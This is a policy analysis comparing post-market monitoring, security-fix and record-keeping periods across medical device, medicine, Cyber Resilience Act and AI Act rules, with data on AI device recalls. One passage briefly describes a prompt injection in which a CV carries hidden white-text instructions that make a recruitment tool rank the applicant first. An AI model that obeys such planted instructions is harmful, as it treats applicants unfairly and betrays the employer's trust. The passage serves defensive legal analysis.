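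The new rules as a whole were meant to speed up responses to safety problems. MHRA's *Table of key changes* (2025) says they will make incidents and trends easier to trace and let the agency act swiftly. Law firm Bevan Brittan's *Navigating the evolving UK medical device landscape* (2025) connects them to a 2020 independent safety review, which raised concerns about how long it took to deal with harm to patients.

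The European Commission proposed a reform of the EU's medical device law in December 2025 and took comments on it from 7 January to 4 March 2026, according to Casus Consulting's *December News*. Manufacturers' obligations will not change unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal.

### Reports that become less frequent

The EU's standard reporting schedule for medicines depends on how long the product has been on sale. The company must report at least every six months for the first two years, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. A company that first sold a drug on 1 March 2029 would have to submit eight reports by 1 March 2039, four of them in the first two years.

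The rule of three helps explain why the early reports matter most. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The drug may reach hundreds of thousands of people in its first years on sale, so early reports can reveal side effects that the trials were too small to detect. By the fifth year, a side effect of that frequency has probably appeared, and another six months of data adds little. Effects that are very rare or slow to develop may still be hidden, which is a reason to keep reporting.

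Since 2012 the schedule has been a default that regulators can override. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list that sets a reporting frequency for each active substance. According to EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, the list is legally binding and takes precedence over the standard cycle. It changes every month, but each amendment takes effect six months after publication. EMA's *Introductory cover note* says that an advisory group sets the frequencies based on risk, and that authorities can request a report at any time. A regulator can therefore go years without requiring a report on a familiar old drug, yet still request one before the next is due if it has a concern.

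The table applies each set of rules to the same example product. Its maker supplies the first unit on 1 March 2029 and the last on 1 March 2035, and expects each unit to work for eight years.

| Rules | How often the company reports | When reporting ends |
|---|---|---|
| US section 522, order issued on 1 March 2029 | Every six months for two years, then yearly | Around September 2033, if the study starts as late as allowed and lasts 36 months |
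| EU devices | Every year, every two years or when necessary, depending on risk | 1 March 2043 |
| British devices | Every one, two or three years, depending on risk | 1 March 2043 |
| EU medicines, standard schedule | Every six months for two years, yearly for two, then every three years | No end date |

### When manufacturers recall AI devices

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the FDA has cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer does not have to run a prospective trial on patients, so much of the evidence about how these devices perform has to come after release.

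On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to collect that evidence. According to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), it wanted practical ways to measure AI devices' performance in real use and to detect, assess and reduce changes in it over time. The request, which followed a November 2024 meeting of the FDA's digital health advisers, does not create a monitoring duty or set a monitoring period.

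Recalls give some idea of when problems are found. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall, so the researchers used a method that allows for short histories. They estimated that 96.6% of devices go one year without a recall, 93.5% go three years and 91.8% go five.

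Those figures imply that 3.4% of devices have their first recall in year one, about 1.6% a year in years two and three, and about 0.9% a year in years four and five. The annual risk therefore falls to about a quarter of its starting level. About a fifth of the devices recalled within five years have their first recall in year four or five.

Lee and colleagues also report that 43.4% of recalls came within 12 months of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% counts recalls rather than devices. The 60 devices had 182 recalls, so a few products with many recalls can shift the percentage a lot.

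Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation, but a quarter came after 1,092 days, almost exactly three years. A 36-month study that began on the day of approval would have missed nearly all of that quarter. The true share of late recalls is probably higher, because devices authorised in 2023 had been followed for less than two years. These figures do not independently confirm those of Lee and colleagues, because both studies used the same FDA list. The recall data come from an earlier analysis of the same 903 devices, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

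The many early recalls are weaker evidence than they seem for the medicines schedule, which puts most of the reports at the start, because the date of a recall shows when the manufacturer acted, not when the fault began or when the harm happened. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, had been on sale for three years before the Michigan study exposed its main fault. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that were not labelled as recalls, so their figures omit any fault that a developer quietly corrected.

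Most of the evidence also concerns hardware that contains AI. In the study by Ren and colleagues, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone programs (14 of 664). Those 14 recalls are weak evidence about when standalone software fails. Among the 43 recalled devices, the most common problem was how people used them (12), followed by software faults (11) and unexpected outputs (10).

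*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other 510(k) devices. AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to notice. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which examined the FDA's adverse-event database for 2010 to 2023, provides some support for the second explanation. Many entries were missing, vague or wrong, and the database did not cover the most important risks of AI devices, such as training data that did not resemble the patients.

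Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The manufacturer would then have to produce evidence even if no one had raised a concern, whereas under section 522 the FDA must identify a question before a study begins.

### Plans for monitoring AI devices

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after release. The figure comes from a 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues of 692 devices cleared through the 510(k) route. That review found that 9.0% of the approvals, or about 62, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which is a narrower category than surveillance plans in general.

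A company can have a monitoring plan without a prospective study, and its public summary may leave out either one. The summaries often left out other information too. Fewer than half gave detailed performance test results, and 81.6% did not report the ages of the people studied. The 9% figure is therefore good evidence that the public cannot see how companies monitor their devices, but weaker evidence that 91% of devices go unmonitored.

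Dolin and colleagues argue that current monitoring is too often manual, occasional and late, and they propose a set of statistical tests with known error rates. One group of tests looks for changes in the data, such as older patients, more cases of flu, or a new guideline that changes which patients count as ill. Another looks for a fall in the model's performance. The simplest of these compares performance before release, M₀, with performance now, M₁, and raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that

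M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ is the largest acceptable drop. Someone has to choose τ in advance, on medical grounds.

One hospital can detect a broad decline in an AI tool's accuracy by itself. Suppose a triage tool ranked 90% of patients correctly before release, and the hospital will tolerate a drop of five percentage points. The hospital therefore tests whether accuracy has fallen below 85%. If it has fallen to 80%, clinicians need to check about 340 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. At five checks a day, that takes about ten weeks. If accuracy has fallen only to 83%, they need about 2,000 checks, which takes more than a year. The same hospital would need 6,000 days to rule out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, which is too long for it to detect rare faults by itself.

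Long monitoring also produces false alarms. A hospital that ran this test every month for eight years would run it 96 times, and if the tool's accuracy were exactly at the limit, about five of those tests would raise a false alarm. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the number of false alarms across many tests.

Average accuracy can also hide a serious failure in a small group of patients. If the tool's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, overall accuracy would drop by only 1.5 points. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a test that compares the pattern of right and wrong answers across different kinds of patient. This test can raise an alarm even if the average has not changed.

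In their scheme, a hospital first tests for changes in the data, then checks performance if it finds one. This saves effort because some of the data tests don't require correct answers. But the results of Vela and colleagues suggest that a hospital that waits until it detects a change in the data could miss a decline in performance. Continuously checking a small random sample of outputs would guard against that, though it would take clinicians' time.

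The main alternative Dolin and colleagues consider is a model that keeps learning after release and so adapts to drift by itself. They object that such a model needs a steady supply of correct answers, which hospitals rarely have, and that it changes constantly, so regulators have no fixed version to examine. Their proposal covers models that predict or diagnose, but not language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. It helps a hospital decide when to act, but not when it can stop monitoring.

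### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

The reporting schedule for medicines depends on evidence accumulating. A tablet sold in year ten contains the same molecule as one sold in year one, so all ten years of data concern one substance, and each new report usually adds less. An update to an AI model interrupts this accumulation, even if a regulator approved the change in advance. OpenAI updated GPT-4o more often than the EU requires reports on a new drug.

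A model that nobody updates is more like a drug, although its setting matters more, as the jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic showed. A drug's setting also changes as doctors prescribe it to new kinds of patient and alongside newer drugs. But a drug acts on the human body, which is much the same in Michigan as in Cleveland. A prediction model also depends on how each hospital records its data, when its doctors order tests and which patients it admits.

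Three years would be a long time to leave such a system unchecked. At 100 patients a day, a hospital would use its triage tool on about 110,000 people between reports. But checks can be more frequent than reports. EU device makers must collect data continuously and report serious incidents within 15 days at most, regardless of when the next periodic report is due. A provider could test its tool's accuracy every month and send the regulator a full report every three years.

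## How long must software makers supply security fixes?

Software makers, like the makers of medical devices, largely choose how long their obligation lasts, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets a minimum period for security fixes. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on how it interprets the Act. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm Lewis Silkin expects national authorities to be guided by it.

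### Choosing the end date

To match the support period to how long the product is expected to be used, a maker must consider what users can reasonably expect, what the product is for, and any EU law on how long such products should last. It may also consider how long competitors support similar products, how long the operating system the product runs on will be available, and how long suppliers will support the main components. The maker records its reasons in the product's technical documentation, and the authorities can ask to see them.

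Under the July guidance, the Act's five years is a minimum, not a default, so a company whose routers usually stay in use for ten years cannot simply promise five years of security fixes. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, wrongly calls five years the default. The Act's example of a product that may need less than five years is a contact-tracing app for a pandemic.

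Makers have some discretion in choosing a support period above the minimum. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that the support period need not match the expected period of use, because the maker weighs all the factors in proportion. A company that expects twelve years of use might defend a support period of ten, but would struggle to defend five. Letting makers consider their competitors' support periods is risky, because if every maker of recruitment software chose five years, each could cite the others to justify its choice. To guard against this, national authorities are to publish average support periods for each category of product, and the Commission can set a higher minimum for a category if the data suggest that makers are choosing inadequate periods.

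The support period runs from the day the maker places the product on the market, which for software can be long before a customer buys it. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) gives an example. A company first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028 and releases a small update, version 1.0.1, two weeks later. Every copy of both versions counts as released on 1 January, whenever the customer buys it. The final guidance keeps this rule, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If the support period is five years, someone who buys the program in December 2032 would get fixes for less than a month.

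Hardware works differently because each unit has its own release date. If a factory makes another 5,000 identical devices in 2030, the maker must set a support period for those units too. But a shop may keep selling the old stock after its support has ended.

The maker must also keep each fix available for ten years after issuing it or until the support period ends, whichever is later. Suppose a company releases a recruitment tool on 1 March 2029, employers install it on their own servers, and the company promises fixes until March 2037. If it issues a fix on 1 June 2036, it must keep that fix available until 1 June 2046. An employer who reinstalls the tool in June 2040 could get every fix issued from June 2030 onwards, but none for flaws discovered after March 2037.

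### Repairing only the newest version

A company that releases a new version every few months could end up with twenty versions to repair at once, so the Act lets it repair only the latest one if users can switch to it free of charge and without extra costs. Under the guidance, staff time, routine testing and changes to settings do not count as extra costs, because any customer who installs updates should expect them. Having to buy new hardware, replace infrastructure or fundamentally change the operating environment does count. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, advises makers to document the costs of switching before they stop repairing an old version.

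The distinction matters for installed AI because a new version may contain a larger model that needs new hardware. If the recruitment tool's second version needs graphics processors that the first did not, the maker cannot make employers buy them and must keep repairing the first version until March 2037. If the second version runs on the old servers, the maker can stop repairing the first as soon as the free upgrade is available.

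An employer would then have to accept a different model to get a security fix. The new model might rank applicants differently, which would make the employer's checks of the old one much less useful. Under the guidance, routine testing is part of the customer's ordinary work. That is reasonable for a video editor, but less so for a system whose rare faults can take tens of thousands of checks to rule out. An employer could argue that so much testing is no longer routine.

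Companies can avoid this problem by fixing the software around a model without changing its weights. For instance, they can fix a flaw in the login page without affecting how the tool ranks people.

### Which AI systems the Act covers

The Act covers software that users obtain and run themselves. Software that people only access on a remote server is not a product under the Act, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the final guidance. An AI model that customers reach only through a browser or by sending requests from their own programs, as with most hosted models, therefore generally falls outside the Act. An AI tool that customers install is covered unless another exclusion applies, as one does for medical devices like the triage tool.

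Apps complicate this division. A company's servers count as part of its app if they process data remotely, the app needs them for one of its functions, and the company developed the server software or had it developed. The Act could therefore cover a chatbot when someone uses it through the company's phone app, but not when they open it in a browser. If a small company builds an app and rents the model from a larger one, the model probably isn't part of the small company's product, because that company didn't develop it. The small company would still have to check that relying on the model doesn't make its app insecure.

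The gap for hosted models is less serious than it looks, because once the provider fixes the model or switches it off, no unrepaired copies remain in use. Medium-sized and larger cloud companies must also manage their security risks under a separate directive.

Some AI apps might qualify for less than five years of support. The European Commission's FAQs allow this for software that, by its nature, can only be sold by subscription and that stops working when the subscription ends, such as some antivirus programs for businesses. The maker of an AI app could argue that its product is similar. But an app that could run without a subscription would not qualify merely because its maker prefers monthly payments.

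It is also unclear which weaknesses in an AI model the maker must fix. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white page, and the recruitment tool follows it and ranks that applicant first. Because an attacker can exploit this weakness, it seems to count as a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act. But a programmer cannot fix it by changing a line of code, as they could with an ordinary bug. The maker might have to retrain the model or filter what it reads, and neither is certain to work. The Commission has said that it may publish further guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that demonstrably meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements already counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

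### Reporting after the fixes stop

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents affecting their products' security, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation or incident, and fuller information within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

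This reporting duty has no end date. Lewis Silkin and Addleshaw Goddard both note that, under the final guidance, it continues after the support period, while the duty to fix flaws stops. Suppose that in 2041 the maker of the recruitment tool learns that criminals are using a flaw in it to copy applicants' files. The maker has 24 hours to warn the authorities and must also tell the affected employers about the flaw and any steps they can take, but it does not have to write a fix. If nobody finds a fix or a workaround, the period for submitting the final report never starts.

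The duty will probably weaken in practice as products age. It applies only once the maker becomes aware of an attack, and according to the Commission's FAQs, the reporting rules do not require makers to look for attacks. The Act's rules on handling vulnerabilities require makers to give outsiders a way to report flaws, but only until support ends. A maker may therefore hear about fewer attacks on a product it no longer supports.

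The reporting duty also covers products released before December 2027. It already applies to an AI tool that employers installed in 2025, but the tool's maker does not have to promise any period of fixes unless it substantially modifies the tool after the Act applies in full.

### Publishing an end date or requiring a length

Besides setting a minimum, the Act makes companies tell buyers when support will end and, where the product can display a message, notify users when that date arrives. A law could require only the disclosure and leave the length of support to the market.

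Requiring only disclosure has advantages. Legislators don't have to guess how long a toaster or a language model will stay in use, and a maker that offers ten years of fixes can advertise it. A large employer choosing between two recruitment tools can compare when their support ends and negotiate for a longer period. Even with a legal minimum, buyers need to know the end date, because software bought late in its support period has little support left.

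But a published end date for support protects only people who read it and can act on it. The applicants whose files the recruitment tool stores never chose the tool and probably don't know its name. Other companies can suffer too, since an attacker who breaks into one connected product can use it to reach others. If most of the harm falls on people other than the buyer, a cheap product with short support can sell well even when everyone knows the end date. A required minimum support period protects those people whether or not the buyer cares about them.

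One weakness of a minimum is that makers may treat it as the target. The Act's link between the support period and expected use is meant to prevent this. Its success will depend largely on whether authorities challenge makers who choose exactly five years, which they cannot do until the rule applies in December 2027.

### Old flaws and unsupported versions of PHP

PHP, a free programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, shows what can happen to people who use software after its support ends. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), an attacker without a login could, under certain conditions, use the flaws to run code on a server. One flaw appeared when a request reached PHP's memory limit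 while PHP was still preparing data, which PHP could then leave unfinished and later treat as valid.

*Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) recounts that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but work on a fix stalled for months. In August 2026, researchers working with AI tools showed how serious the flaw was. If a company had released a product in September 2021 with exactly five years of support, that support would have ended after the researchers' discovery but before the fix.

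Jadin (2026) reports in *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* that PHP's maintainers released security fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5 but none for 8.1 or older. Jadin's web hosting company, Reclaim Hosting, added server rules to block attacks before the fixes came out, patched its shared and managed servers within a day of the release, and upgraded managed sites on 8.1 or older to 8.2. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws on its servers.

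Those customers did well because somebody else could upgrade their software. A person running PHP 8.1 on their own server had to notice the news, move to a newer version and repair anything the move broke. They had little time to do this. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out. The release also increased the danger for anyone still on an old version, because the announcement pointed to technical details of the flaws and attackers could compare the repaired code with the original.

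One upgrade was not enough, either. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete. A site owner who had moved to a supported version in October received these fixes, but one who had only blocked the first attack on an old version did not.

None of these accounts reports how many sites were running unsupported versions or how many break-ins followed, so the case shows how the harm can arise but not how large it was.

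The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not have required a fix for PHP 8.1, because it sets no support period for free software that nobody supplies commercially. But it applies to companies that build such software into products they sell. If a serious flaw appears in a component whose own support has ended, the company must find another remedy, such as replacing the component or writing a patch itself. The same should hold for an installed AI product built around somebody else's open-weight model. The company selling the product would have to remedy serious flaws in the model even if its developer had stopped supporting it.

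### What longer support costs

Each supported version adds work. In October the PHP maintainers had to produce four patched releases, and supporting version 8.1 would have required a fifth. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time and money, who read every report and try to reproduce the problem before reaching a verdict.

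AI has found real flaws, but it has also increased that work. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) reports an influx of security reports and proposed changes as AI tools became popular. Many concern weaknesses that don't meet PHP's definition of a vulnerability but are still worth correcting. The PHP Foundation temporarily hired another developer to deal with them.

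A simple calculation shows how these costs compare with the harm. Let N be the number of copies of an old version still in use, p the chance in a year that an attacker exploits an unrepaired flaw in any one copy, h the average harm when that happens, and C the yearly cost of supporting the version. Another year of support is worth its cost if

N × p × h > C

As an invented example, suppose p is 1%, h is €20,000 and C is €300,000. Each copy then carries an expected harm of €200 a year, so support is worth its cost as long as at least 1,500 copies remain in use. If 24,000 copies are in use today and the number halves every year, it will fall to 1,500 after four years.

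Now suppose AI tools make flaws easier to find, and p doubles to 2%. The threshold drops to 750 copies, which justifies only one more year of support because the number of users is falling so quickly. If the extra reports also double the cost of support, the threshold returns to 1,500 copies and support is again justified for four years. The result depends heavily on how quickly users leave an old version. If the number of copies halved every three years, as it might for software inside factory machines, support would be worth its cost for twelve years.

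The maker will usually want to stop much earlier, because it pays the whole cost of support but suffers only part of the harm. If it bears a tenth of the harm, through lost customers and a damaged reputation, it needs 15,000 copies to justify the expense. In the first example, it would stop after about eight months. A legal minimum makes the maker continue past that point.

Long support can also delay upgrades, since customers have less reason to leave a version that still gets fixes. A free and easy upgrade often protects people better than several more years of patches for the old version, and it costs the maker less. The Act's exception for the newest version rewards makers who offer such an upgrade. The exception helps least with installed AI systems that need new hardware or long retesting after every change, and those systems have the strongest case for separate security fixes throughout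 the support period.

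## How long do AI laws require monitoring and record-keeping?

The EU's AI Act sets exact retention periods for most records but no end date for monitoring. A provider may have to keep monitoring a high-risk system after it is allowed to discard the system's documentation, and long after everyone has deleted the logs of what the system did. By contrast, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a software maker to tell buyers the month in which its security fixes will stop.

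### When a system's lifetime ends

The original AI Act did not define the "lifetime" for which Article 72 requires monitoring. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), did not define it either. It rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two definitions, both about the size of companies.

The Act uses several similar terms for periods of time without defining how they relate. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events over their "lifetime", perform consistently throughout their "lifecycle", and allow human oversight "during the period in which they are in use". Their instructions must also state their "expected lifetime" and the maintenance they need, including software updates.

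A provider could argue that "lifetime" in Article 72 means the expected lifetime stated in its own instructions. That reading would give everyone an end date, as the EU's guidance on medical devices does, but it would also let a provider shorten its monitoring by stating a shorter lifetime.

The alternative reading is that monitoring lasts as long as anyone uses the system. This fits the wording better, because legislators wrote "expected lifetime" in the article on instructions but only "lifetime" in the article on monitoring. It also fits the purpose of monitoring, which the Act defines as learning from a system's use whether it needs corrective or preventive action. A system still in use can need such action after the expected lifetime given in its instructions has ended.

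Suppose the recruitment tool from the earlier example, released on 1 March 2029, has an expected lifetime of eight years, and one employer still uses it in June 2040. The provider's duty to monitor the tool ended in March 2037 if the expected lifetime counts, but still applies in 2040 if actual use counts, even though the provider may not know that this employer exists. The Act lightens this burden by requiring only that monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and by requiring deployers to watch how the system operates and, where relevant, inform the provider.

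Under the amended Article 72, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The original article required a binding template, but it was amended to give providers more flexibility. The Commission could use the new template to ask each provider to state when monitoring will end and why. Authorities could check the answer because the plan is part of the system's technical documentation. But neither the guidance nor the template can change the legal meaning of "lifetime".

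Some providers can add the AI Act's requirements to a monitoring plan they already have, if the result protects people equally well. This option covers AI in products with their own EU monitoring rules, such as medical devices, and certain systems that financial institutions supply, including those that score creditworthiness.

### When monitoring and incident reporting begin

Sources give different start dates for incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the date monitoring and incident reporting began for AI in products such as medical devices. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the start of incident reporting as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated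 products.

The disagreement comes from how legislators drafted the delay. They postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain the test for whether a system is high-risk and most of the duties for high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so their start date remained the Act's general one, 2 August 2026.

Only the later dates matter in practice. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a presentation to member states, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act may formally apply before then, but nobody has to carry them out. The presentation concerned the Commission's proposal, and legislators later replaced its flexible start dates with fixed ones, but the same reasoning applies to the final law.

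The Act's treatment of older systems supports the same conclusion. The Act's bans cover a high-risk system released before the postponed rules apply, but the rest of the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly or public authorities are meant to use it. It would be odd if a provider had to monitor such a system from August 2026 but could stop in December 2027.

The amendment moved machinery to a group of products that Articles 72 and 73 do not cover directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for AI in machinery, including monitoring and incident reporting, to the EU's machinery law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

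### Systems already on the market

The exemption for older systems can last indefinitely and covers a whole model, not just the units already sold. According to the European Union regulation's explanatory notes, a provider that lawfully supplied one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

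Suppose one company first sells a recruitment tool on 1 December 2027 and a competitor first sells a similar one on 3 December. The competitor has to monitor its tool, report serious incidents and keep records. The first company has none of these duties under the Act, even for copies it sells in 2035, unless it changes the design significantly.

Legislators exempted systems already on the market because standards and national authorities were not ready, and because companies could not easily redesign products to meet requirements that did not exist when they sold them. But the exemption rewards providers for leaving old designs unchanged. An unchanged model can still get worse, as most of the models in the study by Vela and colleagues did, so the exemption covers systems that especially need monitoring.

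Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed the design. If a city council and a private company rank job applicants with equally old tools, the council's applicants could therefore gain protection in 2030 that the company's applicants never get.

### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

A provider must keep documents for ten years, including the technical documentation, the description of its quality management system and its declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. If an independent body assessed the system, the provider must also keep that body's decisions and the records of any changes it approved. Importers must keep their own copies of the instructions, the declaration and any certificate for ten years, so some of the paperwork should survive if the provider loses it.

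Logs are records that a system makes automatically as it runs. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. The provider will usually hold the logs of a hosted system, while those of an installed system will usually be on the customer's servers.

Six months is a minimum, and a company that always deletes logs at that point may be deleting them too early. If unfair rejections typically take a year to come to light, an employer would struggle to argue that six months is long enough for a recruitment tool. Other laws can lengthen or shorten the period. Data-protection law, for instance, limits how long a company may keep personal data. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

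The Act also leaves open much of what logs must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database, logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, logs only have to record events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. A recruitment tool's log might therefore record that the tool processed an application, but not the CV or the reasons for the ranking.

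These rules could still change for AI in regulated products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people equally well, and it may then limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including the provider's duties to keep documents and logs. The Commission could not limit the deployer's duty to keep logs, so a hospital using such a product would still have to keep its own logs for at least six months.

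### Certificates that expire

Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether products meet EU rules. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses listed in Annex III. The provider can renew it repeatedly, each time for up to the same maximum, but only after a new assessment. The notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct it in time.

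Renewal means a system is reviewed again even if nobody has complained. The expiring clearances that Lee and colleagues suggested for medical AI would have the same effect.

Nearly all the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, never get this check. The provider assesses its own system before release and receives no certificate, so there is nothing to renew. The Act requires another assessment only if the provider substantially modifies the system.

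Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers can choose self-assessment only if they fully apply official technical standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards had appeared, on quality management, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). If the others are still missing when the rules start to apply, and the Commission has issued no substitute, these providers will need certificates. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

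### Repeated reviews of general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The AI Act has separate rules for the companies that develop them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

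The guidelines treat a model's development as one lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run (the first stage of training) and includes everything the same company later does to the model, before or after release. On this view, OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o were changes to one model, and the company could not treat its safety work as finished when it released the first version. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant.

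The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives details of timing. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show how they comply, or they can demonstrate compliance in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must keep documentation for each model for at least ten years after its initial release, unless the model is free, open-source and poses no systemic risk. If a signatory releases a model in January 2027 and keeps updating it until January 2034, it has to keep the documents on the last update for only three more years.

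The Code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones. Their developers must write a safety framework explaining how they test for dangers and when they will act. They must review the framework at least once a year after release, and earlier after a serious incident, a near miss or a notable change in what the model can do. They must also repeat the full risk assessment if their reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, or if people substantially change how they use the model or build it into other systems.

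This last trigger matters because new tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous. With only an annual review, such a change could go unexamined for almost twelve months. The trigger shortens that delay only if the developer notices the change, so the Code also requires continuous monitoring. Listed methods include collecting reports from users, paying people who find flaws, and watching code repositories and social media. A developer can watch repositories and social media even for an open-weight model whose copies it cannot see.

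A signatory must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated safety report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Because the duty covers only a company's most capable models, it can end for an older model when a successor is released, even if millions of people still use the older one.

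A provider must first report a serious incident within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, and has longer to report other kinds of harm. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep each record for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the record, whichever is later. For example, if a company resolves an incident on 1 March 2029 and files its final report on 30 April, it must keep that report until at least 30 April 2034. It must keep records of its wider safety work for at least ten years.

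### Reporting under American state laws

State laws in the United States focus on the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), and their shortest deadlines are for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

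California also requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year. A developer may redact parts of a published document, for example to protect trade secrets, but must then keep the full text for five years. That lets the state examine what the company knew, but the rule does not require records of what a model told a particular user. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

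The table puts these periods beside those in the EU's rules.

| Law or code | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor a high-risk system | Its "lifetime", which the Act does not define |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Report a serious incident | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Keep documents | 10 years from release |
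| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keep logs | At least 6 months |
| AI Act, Article 44 | Renew a certificate, if the system needs one | At most every 5 years for regulated products, every 4 for Annex III |
| EU Code of Practice | Review the safety framework | At least once a year |
| EU Code of Practice | Update the safety report on the most capable models | At least every 6 months, with exceptions |
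| EU Code of Practice | Keep model documentation | At least 10 years from release |
| EU Code of Practice | Keep incident records | At least 5 years |
| EU Code of Practice | Keep other safety records | At least 10 years |
| California SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| California SB 53 | Keep the full text of redacted documents | 5 years |
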